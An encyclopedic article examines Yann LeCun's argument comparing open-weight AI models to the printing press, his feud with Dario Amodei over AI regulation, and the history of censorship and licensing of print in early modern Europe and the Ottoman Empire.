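# Yann LeCun's comparison of open AI models to the printing press

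## LeCun's argument and how he has used it since 2023

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the training of large neural networks that today's AI depends on. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025, and now teaches at New York University and chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Since 2023 he has argued that AI spreads knowledge as the printing press did and may bring a new Renaissance. In his view, people who would restrict AI repeat the mistake of the Catholic Church and the Ottoman sultans, who he says resisted the press to keep control over what their subjects knew.

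Much of the dispute is about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. LeCun usually says "open source", which strictly also requires open code and information about the training data. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor, change or withdraw it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and is LeCun's most frequent opponent on this subject, described the difference to a US Senate committee on July 25, 2023. He said that a company that controls its model can watch how people use it, cut off a user and change what the model will do, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) quotes the testimony, which LeCun attacked three years later.

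LeCun also has a practical stake in open models. By his own account in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders argued week after week in 2023 over whether to release Llama 2, the company's large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word). LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pushed hard to release it, until Mark Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Many startups then built on the model. Meta has since become more guarded, and the leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories.

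### The comparison from 2023 to 2026

LeCun first used the comparison to oppose a proposed pause in AI training, which had little to do with open weights. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed on March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). LeCun did not sign, and wrote "I disagree with its premise" in a tweet that he later deleted, according to Yao's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* (2023).

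In early April 2023, in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, LeCun called the proposed six-month pause "a new wave of obscurantism", meaning the deliberate withholding of knowledge. He said the Church had warned that print would destroy society, "And it did." People read the Bible for themselves, which led to the Protestant movement and a couple of hundred years of religious wars in Europe. But print also spread science, rationalism and democracy, so he judged its overall effect good. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press because its rulers feared thinking outside religious orthodoxy or threats to their political power, and a region then strong in mathematics and science became "an intellectual backwater". He argued that AI would amplify human intelligence and might bring a new renaissance. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*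 contains the full conversation, which DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *AI startups face compute shortage* (2023) mentioned the following week.

Within two weeks of the letter, LeCun's comparison already included the Church, the Ottomans, the wars and the renaissance, but not open weights. He was defending research, and he told Ng that governments should regulate AI products that endanger the public, as they do drugs, cars and airplanes. This distinction between research and products fits poorly with his history, because a printed Bible was a product and, by his own account, the authorities feared people reading it.

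LeCun kept making the comparison on Twitter through the year. A 2024 essay, *Artifical Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*, collects the posts, in which he cited first the Church, then the Ottomans, then an economic-history article on Ottoman printing. In August he used the argument against calls to ban AI in content creation. In November he backed the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, who blamed the Ottoman Empire's decline mainly on its ban on the press.

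On the podcast *20VC*, also in 2023, LeCun emphasized the benefits. He said AI would "bring a new renaissance for humanity, a new form of enlightenment", because everyone would have the equivalent of a staff of people smarter than themselves. Deciphr's *20VC Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* gives the passage, along with a sharper version of the Church's motive, which was that people who could read the Bible would no longer need to talk to priests. WIRED interviewed him that December and added an editorial note pointing out that the Church had used the press itself. This complicates the comparison, because it means the Church was not simply trying to stop printing.

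In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun expanded on the Ottoman part of the comparison. He said the empire had banned the press for 200 years, but only for Arabic; printers could work in Latin or Hebrew. He had assumed that the rulers wanted to protect their power and religious dogma, but Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister, told him that the ban also protected a powerful corporation of calligraphers. LeCun drew a parallel with jobs, asking, "Who are we protecting by banning AI?" He said economists had assured him that AI would shift people between professions gradually and would not cause mass unemployment. The exchange appears in Lex Clips' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024). Historians still argue over why the Ottomans took up print so late, and *The Ottoman Printing Press Debate* (Kuru, 2026) is a recent contribution.

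LeCun also told Fridman that he had been proud of the analogy until he found that someone else had made it first. Such comparisons are older than the current AI boom. *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a 1998 paper by James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, compared networked computers to the press and concluded that governments should leave the internet unregulated. In the spring of 2023, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the signatories of the pause letter whether their reasons would have applied to almost any new technology, including the printing press. He was testing their reasoning, though, and said that he could imagine coming to support a pause himself.

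In 2026 LeCun began to explain more precisely how language models resemble the printing press. He said at India's AI summit that they "are mostly information retrieval systems". He argued that they compress and serve up knowledge that people have already created, which makes them "a natural evolution of the printing press", libraries and search engines. French Tech Journal reported the remarks in *Yann LeCun pushes back on AGI hype at India AI summit*.

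In June, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, LeCun used the comparison both to criticize Anthropic and to defend it. He accused Anthropic and companies like it of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and said that anyone who blocks such a technology as too dangerous is being "a medieval obscurantist". He dismissed the worst security scenarios by comparing them to the spam and scams that came with email, which people then dealt with. He defended Anthropic, however, against the US government. The Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) describes the measure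 as a block on foreigners' use of the models, Fable and Mythos 5, and reports that LeCun likened it to banning the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

Both models were closed. LeCun considers that a fundamental flaw, but he still objected to the block. He therefore uses the comparison to defend access to AI in general, though he cares most about open weights. His remark also leaves room for some safety rules. He did not say how to tell a safety rule from a block, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

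Later that month he gave a keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in New York. He called the two dangers that people most often raise against open models, cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, "very widely overstated". He said that limiting access on such grounds was like limiting the press in the 15th century to control what it would spread. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) printed the speech in full. LeCun offered little evidence in the speech that the dangers are small, and the comparison cannot provide any, because if a model did give real help with a weapon, the history of print would not make that help less dangerous.

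On October 1, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun had called Amodei "deluded". In Seoul on October 12, LeCun rejected calls from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to slow development. He said that current AI, outside mathematics and software, replays knowledge humanity has already built up, and that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports these remarks without mentioning the printing press, but they are relevant to the comparison, which depends on language models carrying existing knowledge. The point about tuning applies better to closed models than to open ones, which users can retune.

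On Sunday, November 22, LeCun reposted a video of Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" ever since GPT-2 to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. LeCun called this a new form of medieval obscurantism and compared it to the Ottomans banning the printing press for Arabic to "keep in control of the dogma". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes these remarks and adds that the post LeCun was answering had nearly a million views by Monday morning. Amodei had written in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

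GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Amodei was a research executive there. The company at first held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), researchers at Cornell University later measured the credibility of the model's writing on a ten-point scale. The full version scored 6.91, and a model half its size, which OpenAI had released in August 2019, scored 6.72. Holding back the largest version could not have achieved much once the smaller one was out, so LeCun has a point about that episode. But his charge is about Amodei's motive, and the scores are not evidence of that.

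### The argument in five steps

LeCun has never set the argument out formally. Put together from these occasions, it runs as follows:

1. The printing press spread knowledge to people who had not had it.
2. Rulers, the Church and the Ottoman sultans among them, resisted it to keep control.
3. Its gains exceeded its harms, including 200 years of religious conflict in Europe.
4. Language models are the same kind of technology.
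5. So those who restrict access to language models repeat the rulers' error.

LeCun freely makes a large concession in the third step. He told Fridman that without the press there would have been no Enlightenment and no American or French Revolution, and that he doubts anyone today would call its overall effect negative. That judgment covers several centuries as a whole, and would have been little comfort to people who lived through the wars. It also doesn't settle whether some narrower rule could have reduced the harm and kept the benefits. LeCun told Ng that society should maximize a technology's good effects and minimize its bad ones, and that this need not mean stopping it, a view that many people who want safety rules for AI could accept.

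The second step supplies the word "obscurantism". The conclusion could stand without any claim about motives, since a restriction can be a mistake even if the people behind it mean well, but the accusation would have to be dropped. LeCun has also described the motive for the Ottoman ban differently over time, citing religious and political control in 2023, the calligraphers' trade in 2024 and dogma again in 2026. These can all be true together (he told Fridman that the ban was only "in part" for the calligraphers), but they suggest different people to blame today. A ruler protecting dogma resembles a government or company that wants to decide what people may know. A guild protecting its income is more like workers who fear for their jobs or, as LeCun now suggests of Anthropic, a firm that would rather not compete with free models.

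The fourth step is the only one about AI, and LeCun has supported it in two ways that are in tension. In 2023 he promised a renaissance because AI would give everyone a staff of clever assistants. By 2026 he was stressing that language models do little beyond storing and retrieving what people already know. That description makes them more like presses but less like clever assistants. LeCun could fairly answer that presses changed a great deal without having any intelligence. But he makes exceptions for coding and mathematics. He told the UN audience that models can "invent new things a little bit" in those fields, so by his own account that is where they least resemble presses.

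### Many assistants, as many newspapers

LeCun's second argument for open models compares AI assistants to newspapers. People increasingly ask an assistant instead of going to the original source. If that continues, he told the UN meeting, people will get nearly all their information through assistants. No AI system is unbiased, so if a handful of companies in the United States and China supply all the assistants, the biases of those few will shape what everyone else reads, harming languages, cultures and democracy. People therefore need a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to build a strong model of their own, so LeCun sees open models that anyone can adapt as the only way to get that variety.

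LeCun is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a shared AI model, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). The AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, leads the project. It uses federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each country, university or company trains on its own material, on its own computers if it has them, and the partners exchange only parameter vectors, the lists of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone may then tune the shared model for a particular population. A first workshop met in Paris in early May 2026, with participants from several EU countries, Britain, India, Japan, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD have also joined the project.

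Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica supported the case for open models at the UN meeting, as Vaughan-Nichols reported in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (2026). LeCun believes a joint effort on open models could overtake closed ones, though he concedes that the models countries have built for themselves so far are "good" but "not great".

LeCun's argument about a few companies filtering what the world reads does not depend on his account of what the Church or the sultans did. It is also a more specific argument for open weights than the comparison with Gutenberg's press. If Anthropic sold its closed models in every country, that would resolve his complaint at VivaTech about the US block, but not his worry about a handful of suppliers.

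## How Church and state treated printing in western Europe, 1450–1700

The historical record supports only part of LeCun's claim that the Church resisted the press to keep control. Churchmen were among printers' earliest and best customers, and some bishops brought presses to their cities. Some of these men also issued the first censorship laws for print, and Protestant governments later passed very similar ones.

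### The Church as a customer

Johannes Gutenberg, who developed printing with movable type in Mainz, probably printed single-sheet indulgences shortly before 1455, according to Bridwell Library's *Beginnings in Mainz*. An indulgence was a certificate that reduced the punishment for a person's sins, usually in return for a payment. Indulgences suited the press because every buyer received the same text with a different name filled in. In the mid-1460s two German printers, Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, set up one of Italy's first presses in the Benedictine monastery at Subiaco, then moved to Rome. Kawohl notes in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* that the Vatican librarian credited Cardinal Nicholas of Cusa with arranging for "this holy art" to come to Rome from Germany.

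Kawohl writes mainly about Rudolf of Scherenberg, prince-bishop of Würzburg, whose priests were using service books in poor condition. In 1477 Rudolf commissioned printed instructions for correcting the books by hand, but 250 copies were still in stock six years later. He also recruited three printers from Strasbourg and gave them a privilege, an exclusive right to the work. In 1479 they produced a breviary (a book of daily prayers) for the whole diocese. Kawohl argues that Rudolf wanted identical texts more than cheap ones. People were not yet used to identical texts. When a printer produced a missal for Regensburg in 1485, proofreaders checked every copy separately and thanked God for the miracle that they all matched.

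The historian Andrew Pettegree emphasizes in *The Book in the Renaissance* (2010) how much early printers needed work from the Church and town governments. A large book tied up a printer's money for months, and many printers went bankrupt, while a bishop or town council paid quickly for indulgences and ordinances. Church work stayed profitable after the Reformation. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of one officially approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

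### The first critics

A few churchmen hated the press. According to *The war against printing* in Engelsberg Ideas, Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar on the Venetian island of Murano, wrote in the late 15th century that the pen was a virgin and the printing press "a whore". *Benedictine monks versus Gutenberg* (2025) quotes a petition that appears to be de Strata's, though the article credits it to Benedictine monks. The petitioner complained that cheap books inflamed the young, that a girl could now read Ovid "to learn sinfulness", and that true writers were starving. He also said that writing "brings gold for us".

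According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the Venetian authorities left printers almost uncontrolled until 1515, when they appointed an official reviser of books, whose main job was to make sure that editions were accurate enough to sell. Niccolò Perotti, a bishop and classical scholar, had also been concerned about accuracy. Annoyed by careless editions of ancient authors, he proposed in 1470 that the pope have books checked before printing.

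Other critics were milder. Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote a book in 1492 arguing that copying by hand was in many ways better than printing. But on the whole he considered print a divinely inspired aid, as Brann shows in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*. Elizabeth Eisenstein's *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011), a history of attitudes to print, takes its title from this mixture of praise and alarm.

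### From the Mainz edict to the Index

On March 22, 1485, Archbishop Berthold of Mainz, the city where Gutenberg had worked, issued the first censorship edict for a whole archdiocese. He forbade his subjects to translate any work into German, or to trade in translations, without prior approval from scholars he had chosen. Offenders faced excommunication, fines and the loss of their books. Berthold called printing a "divine art" that greedy men were abusing. He argued that German was too poor to convey the meaning of Greek and Latin writers, and asked how ignorant men and women could find the true sense of Scripture.

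Here a Church ruler was trying to keep texts away from ordinary readers, which is close to what LeCun describes. Rudolf of Scherenberg, who had paid for the Würzburg breviary, used print to publicize the edict. Both men may have feared unrest as well as religious error. In 1476 the shepherd Hans Böhm had preached near Würzburg that God would abolish taxes and class distinctions. He reportedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 before the authorities burned him at the stake.

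Popes adopted pre-publication licensing, which required an authority to approve a text before it was printed, partly because German bishops asked them to. Innocent VIII issued the first general papal regulation in 1487, in a bull (a formal decree) sent to the University of Cologne, according to *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021).

On May 4, 1515, Leo X extended licensing to every diocese through the Fifth Lateran Council's decree *On printing books*. He wrote that people had perfected printing "with God's assistance", and that it let them own many books "at small expense" and would produce scholars able to convert unbelievers. But he had heard complaints about books that contained errors of faith or attacked prominent people. From then on, a printer needed signed approval from the bishop or his delegate and from the local inquisitor. A printer who went ahead without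 it would lose the books to a public burning, pay a hundred ducats, stop work for a year and be excommunicated. Leo also threatened to excommunicate examiners who charged for approval or delayed it. In practice, one inquisitor might condemn a book that another had accepted, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *May 4*.

Martin Luther's pamphlets against the Church spread through German towns from 1517 despite licensing. Pettegree's *Brand Luther* (2015) describes how Luther and the printers of Wittenberg made each other successful. In 1521 Emperor Charles V issued the Edict of Worms, which banned printing, owning or reading Luther's works.

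King Francis I of France was the only one of these rulers who tried to stop printing altogether. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters against the Mass in Paris and other French towns, he banned all printing in the kingdom on pain of hanging. The Parlement of Paris, the high court that registered royal laws, resisted. Within about six weeks Francis suspended the ban and proposed to authorize twelve printers instead.

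In 1544 the University of Paris published a list of forbidden books, and authorities in Louvain, Venice, Portugal and Spain soon had their own. Pope Paul IV issued the first Index for the whole Church in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and a papal commission published a revised Index in 1564, with general rules for controlling the press.

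The new rules allowed expurgation, so a book could circulate once censors had removed or changed the offending passages. The Church later applied this to Copernicus's book, which argued that the Earth moves around the Sun. According to *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023), Pope Clement VII had heard of the theory in 1533 and liked it. In 1616 the officials in charge of the Index suspended the book pending correction, and they published the corrections in 1620.

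### How control worked: the Stationers' Company

In England the Crown shared control of printing with a trade guild, the Stationers' Company of London, which scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers had founded in 1403. Henry VIII introduced licensing by proclamation, as Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*. The guild requested a royal charter in 1542 but did not get one until Mary I granted it in 1557. Under the charter, only members and people with a royal licence could print in England. A member who wanted to print a book got permission from the Company's wardens and entered the title in its register, and no other member could then print it.

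Mary wrote in the charter that she wanted a remedy for "seditious and heretical books", and some historians have concluded that she granted the guild a monopoly in return for policing the press. Deazley (2008) doubts this in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, as do several historians he quotes. They think the guild simply wanted what other guilds had. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, confirmed the charter in 1559 without removing its commitment to Catholic doctrine. Of the 1,600 entries in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about fifty record an official licence, nearly all from a bishop or archbishop. Control tightened later, and the share of entries with Church approval reached 42 percent in the 1580s.

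By then the Company's leading members had learned to appeal to the Crown's fears. In 1577 the city had nearly 200 printers, but no more than ten stationers held the privileges for the most profitable books, including Bibles, law books and almanacs. John Wolfe led the poorer printers in pirating these books, and went to prison in 1582 for insisting that anyone could print any lawful book. He later gave in and received Company membership and a share in a privilege.

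*Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (Deazley, 2008) describes two arguments that the privileged printers sent the government in May 1586 for keeping their monopolies. The first was that nobody would pay an author for a new book if rivals could copy it for free. The second was that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, but not if "onlie knowne men" did. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court, gave them most of what they wanted. It ordered every printer to register his press with the Stationers' Company, confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge, and let the Company's wardens seize and smash illegal presses. The episode is a good precedent for LeCun's suspicion that a firm may exaggerate a danger to keep out competitors. But the printers' argument about copying was reasonable, and it is why copyright exists.

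Parliament put the system into a single statute in 1662, the Licensing Act. Its text, in British History Online's *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing*, set out these steps:

1. The printer entered the book in the Company's register and gave a handwritten copy to a licenser. Secretaries of state licensed history and politics, senior judges licensed law, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London licensed most other subjects.
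2. The licenser could demand a second copy of an English book and keep it, so that the printer could not secretly change the text.
3. The printer put the licence and his own name in the book, and the author's name if the licenser asked for it.
4. Importers brought foreign books in through London, where a scholar and a member of the Company inspected the packages.
5. Anyone who set up a press had to notify the Company, and so did a carpenter or smith who made parts for one. The number of master printers was to fall to twenty as older ones died.

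Roger L'Estrange, who became chief licenser in 1663, did not trust the Stationers to police their own trade. According to Gale, the government did not enforce the Act strictly.

England was Protestant, and its short-lived republic also legislated against unlicensed books, in 1649. *The Index of Prohibited Books*, the Catholic Herald's review of Vose's history of the Index, asks why most Protestant cultures preferred free expression to enforcing orthodoxy, but England's governments mostly did not have that preference before 1695.

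### Milton, Locke and punishment after publication

John Milton published *Areopagitica*, the most famous attack on licensing, in November 1644, a year after Parliament revived the system during the English Civil War. He traced licensing to the popes and the Inquisition, expecting this to embarrass Protestant readers. He argued that readers need to meet error to recognize truth, and that no licenser is wise enough to judge every book in advance. He added that licensing does not work, because banned books circulate anyway.

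Milton wanted the press to remain subject to law. He accepted a rule that books should carry the printer's name, and once a harmful book was published, he wanted the authorities to burn it and punish those responsible. He also refused to tolerate Catholic writing. In 1651 he himself licensed the republic's official newsbook. When the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II ordered two of Milton's works suppressed.

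The two systems differ partly in who has to act. Under licensing, an official can suppress a book by doing nothing, whereas with punishment after publication, the book reaches readers and the state then has to make a case against a particular person. Punishment after publication is not always gentler, since in 1581 Parliament made it a capital crime to write or print seditious attacks on the queen. But a printer who could stay within the law no longer needed permission to publish.

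The Licensing Act lapsed from 1679 to 1685 and ended for good in May 1695. The philosopher John Locke had lobbied against it through his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Locke defended a man's "liberty to print whatever he would speak", provided that he answered for it afterwards, according to Free Speech History's *1695*. But most of his anger was about the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" and its expensive, badly printed editions of the classics. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) reports that the House of Commons gave similar reasons for letting the Act go. Members complained about monopoly and restraint of trade, and said that the common law could deal with treasonable books. The historian Thomas Macaulay, quoted by Kazan, later remarked that they said "not a word" on whether unlicensed printing was good for society. Governments then relied mainly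 on prosecutions for seditious libel, including one against Daniel Defoe over a pamphlet of 1702, according to Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005).

### Where control failed and what it cost

Most controls stopped at a border. When the Paris theologians banned books, printers in Lyon and Montpellier took over some of the trade, and presses in Holland printed more. The Spanish Inquisition insisted on its own lists of banned books and did not consider the Roman ones binding. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, had so many separate governments that no censor could supervise its presses. English smugglers were active enough that in 1558, a year after chartering the Stationers, Mary issued a proclamation against foreign and secretly printed books. Printers also lied about where they worked. In the 1580s John Wolfe printed Machiavelli in Italian in London,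 with Palermo on the title page.

Becker and colleagues measured how well the lists of forbidden books worked. They identified 2,118 condemned authors and looked for them in a catalogue of 709,986 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list, they compared how often nearby cities printed condemned authors and other authors, before and after the list came out. Including the other authors accounts for any author's possible loss of readers over time.

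Before the Paris list of 1544, a condemned author had about a 2.3 percent chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. The list cut this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The Louvain and Venice lists also had clear effects. Effects were usually larger inside the issuing authority's territory. The evidence for the Roman Index of 1559 is weaker. The Spanish list made little difference, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers away from such books. The later lists had little effect on Protestant authors, but the Rome and Parma lists reduced the printing of other condemned writers.

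The researchers also found that cities printing a larger share of forbidden books attracted more famous people and grew faster. This is weaker evidence that censorship slowed growth, because such cities may have been livelier or freer for other reasons.

Blasutto and de la Croix tried to estimate how much Church censorship harmed Italian scholarship. They used modern library catalogues to count the editions of work by nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. The median fell from 93 editions per scholar for those of 1470–1539 to 27 for those of 1680–1749, while the median for Europe as a whole hardly changed. The Church censored 11 percent of the earlier group, whose median was about thirteen times the overall one. It censored 5 percent of the later group, whose median was about six times the overall one. The most able people may have moved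 to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for example, gave up mathematics for Church law.

To separate censorship from other causes, the two economists built a model with "compliant" and "revolutionary" books. Each generation learns from the books that the last one printed, so the quality of revolutionary knowledge, $k^R$, develops as

$$k^R_{t+1} = (1+\nu)\, m_t\, \mu_{t+1}\, k^R_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the share of printers who produce revolutionary books, $\mu_{t+1}$ is the number of books a person can buy, and $\nu$ measures the contribution of new ideas. Censorship leaves fewer revolutionary books to learn from, so the next ones are worse and more printers switch to compliant books. Even modest censorship can do a lot of damage over several generations. In the model, suppressing 18 percent of revolutionary books reduced the share of nonconformist authors from 52 percent to 29 percent.

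The economists concluded that without censorship the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher, which does not mean 43 percent more books. About half the loss came from people choosing compliant work. Italy's economic decline had about a quarter as large an effect as censorship. The 43 percent depends on the model, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. The comparison with the economy covers falling incomes but leaves out some other suggested causes, such as the power of the guilds. However, the falling output and the changing profile of censored authors appear directly in the data, and they fit the idea that censorship discouraged good scholars.

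LeCun is therefore wrong if he means that the Church hated the press, since popes and bishops praised it, paid for it and used it. He is right that they tried to control what people read, partly to protect their own authority, and the evidence suggests that this harmed learning. But the same criticism applies to Protestant rulers, and to printers who helped them in return for a monopoly.

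## What print changed in Europe, and why the Ottomans printed little

LeCun's argument depends on the claims that print produced the Enlightenment in Europe and that its absence held back learning under the Ottomans. There is good evidence that print changed Europe, but less evidence that it produced the Enlightenment. The claim about the Ottomans is much weaker.

### Eisenstein's thesis and Johns's objection

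The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the fullest case for print in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She described three main effects:

- **Dissemination:** a scholar who once had to travel between libraries could own many books, compare them and notice where they disagreed.
- **Standardisation:** readers in distant towns could look at the same page, map or table, and a printer who heard of a mistake could correct it in the next edition.
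- **Preservation:** a text in hundreds of copies was unlikely to disappear, while hand-copied texts tended to pick up errors and get lost.

Astronomy shows how these worked together. As a student in the 1560s, Tycho Brahe could compare printed tables based on Copernicus with older ones based on Ptolemy. He saw that both were wrong and set out to make better observations.

The Renaissance, which LeCun hopes to see repeated, began without print. The poet Petrarch, who did much to revive the study of ancient Rome, died in 1374, about eighty years before Gutenberg's Bible. Eisenstein responded that Europe's earlier revivals of ancient learning, under Charlemagne and in the 12th century, had faded, and that the Italian one lasted because printers multiplied its texts before they could be lost again. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, and it gives print a smaller role than LeCun does,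 since it credits print with preserving the revival, not starting it.

The British historian Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that Eisenstein had treated reliability as a property of the printing press. Early printers corrected pages during a print run and bound the corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of one edition differed. Pirates reprinted popular books carelessly. Readers in 17th-century London judged a book partly by who had printed and sold it. In Johns's account, print was made trustworthy over a long period by people and institutions, including the Stationers' Company, with its register, and the Royal Society, England's scientific academy, which chose its own printers.

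Eisenstein had called the press "an agent" of change, but never the only one. She and Johns debated its role in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, cites their exchange as evidence that scholars still disagree about print's role, but adds that even those who play it down accept that it contributed a great deal. According to Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025), the historian Rab Houston took a middle position. He thought printing changed how people reasoned, but slowly and in ways that depended on social, economic and political conditions.

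If Eisenstein is right, cheap copying caused most of the change, and governments mainly needed to avoid interfering. On Johns's account, some of the rules and organizations around the press helped make it useful, even though the Stationers also used theirs to keep out rivals.

### What economists have measured

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities with and without early presses in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Printers had set up in about 200 of more than 1,000 cities by 1500. Before printing, these 200 had grown no faster than the others. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 20 percentage points more than the others, while the average city grew about 30 percent.

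This comparison could mislead, because printers may have picked towns that were already likely to grow. Dittmar therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. The few men who knew how to cast type had mostly learned the trade there, and their equipment was heavy, so nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before printing. If distance affected later growth only by making a press more likely, it can separate the effect of the press from the town's existing prospects. Using this method, Dittmar estimated that a press raised a city's growth by about 60 percentage points. He found no significant effect using distance from Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg.

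This is strong evidence that presses helped the cities that had them. But city growth doesn't necessarily mean that people became more enlightened, and Dittmar emphasizes practical books, such as merchants' manuals of arithmetic and bookkeeping. Some of the growth may also have come from people moving in from towns without a press, so the gain to Europe as a whole could be smaller than these cities' growth suggests.

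Jared Rubin, also an economist, applied the same method to religion in *Printing and Protestants* (2014). He found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The method's assumption is harder to accept here because many cities near Mainz shared a language and a political system with Luther's Saxony, though Rubin controlled for several such differences. Print also reached people who could not read. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin point out in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010) that preachers read the pamphlets aloud and printers sold pictures attacking the pope.

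### Religious war and witch trials

Rubin's result supports LeCun's concession that print helped cause the religious wars. The link from Protestant cities to war is less certain, since princes also fought over land and power. One of these wars, the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire.

Print also spread false and deadly beliefs. In 1486 the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches. To study its influence, Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao compared the publication dates of witch-hunting manuals with the dates of trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 (*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, 2024). Trials tended to follow new editions and to spread from one city to its neighbours. Across Europe, courts executed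 about 45,000 people for witchcraft.

The manuals cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the trials took place after 1560, more than seventy years after Kramer's book appeared. Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ argued in *Witch Trials* (2018) that persecution was worst where Catholics and Protestants competed for followers. Both accounts may be right, and if print helped divide the churches, it contributed to the trials in both ways. Licensing would probably not have stopped Kramer, who printed a papal bull against witchcraft at the front of his book.

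### The supposed Ottoman ban

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, but nobody has found either decree. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to the French priest and traveller André Thevet, who published it in 1584. Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, quotes the passage, in which Thevet dates the first decree to 1483 and gives no source. Thevet was not a careful writer. Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, recalls that Thevet knew no Arabic and was sued by a man whose account of the Americas he had published without credit.

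Schwartz found two real decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III told his officials to protect two Italian merchants after people seized their goods, including printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III permitted a press in Istanbul. Schwartz argues that the story of a ban survived because it suited European writers who wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inferiority. Blair notes that 19th-century historians within the empire also used the history of printing to argue that religion should have less influence.

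The Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, according to a 1916 article cited by Coşgel and colleagues, so a decree of 1485 could have existed and left no copy. People's actions are better evidence against a general ban than the missing documents. Leber reports that Bayezid accepted a printed Italian geography as a gift in 1483. In 1493 David and Samuel ibn Nahmias, Jewish refugees from Spain, published a code of Jewish law in Istanbul, the first book printed in the empire. The city's printers eventually produced about 800 works in Hebrew characters, according to Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. Armenians opened a press there in 1567 and Greeks in 1627.

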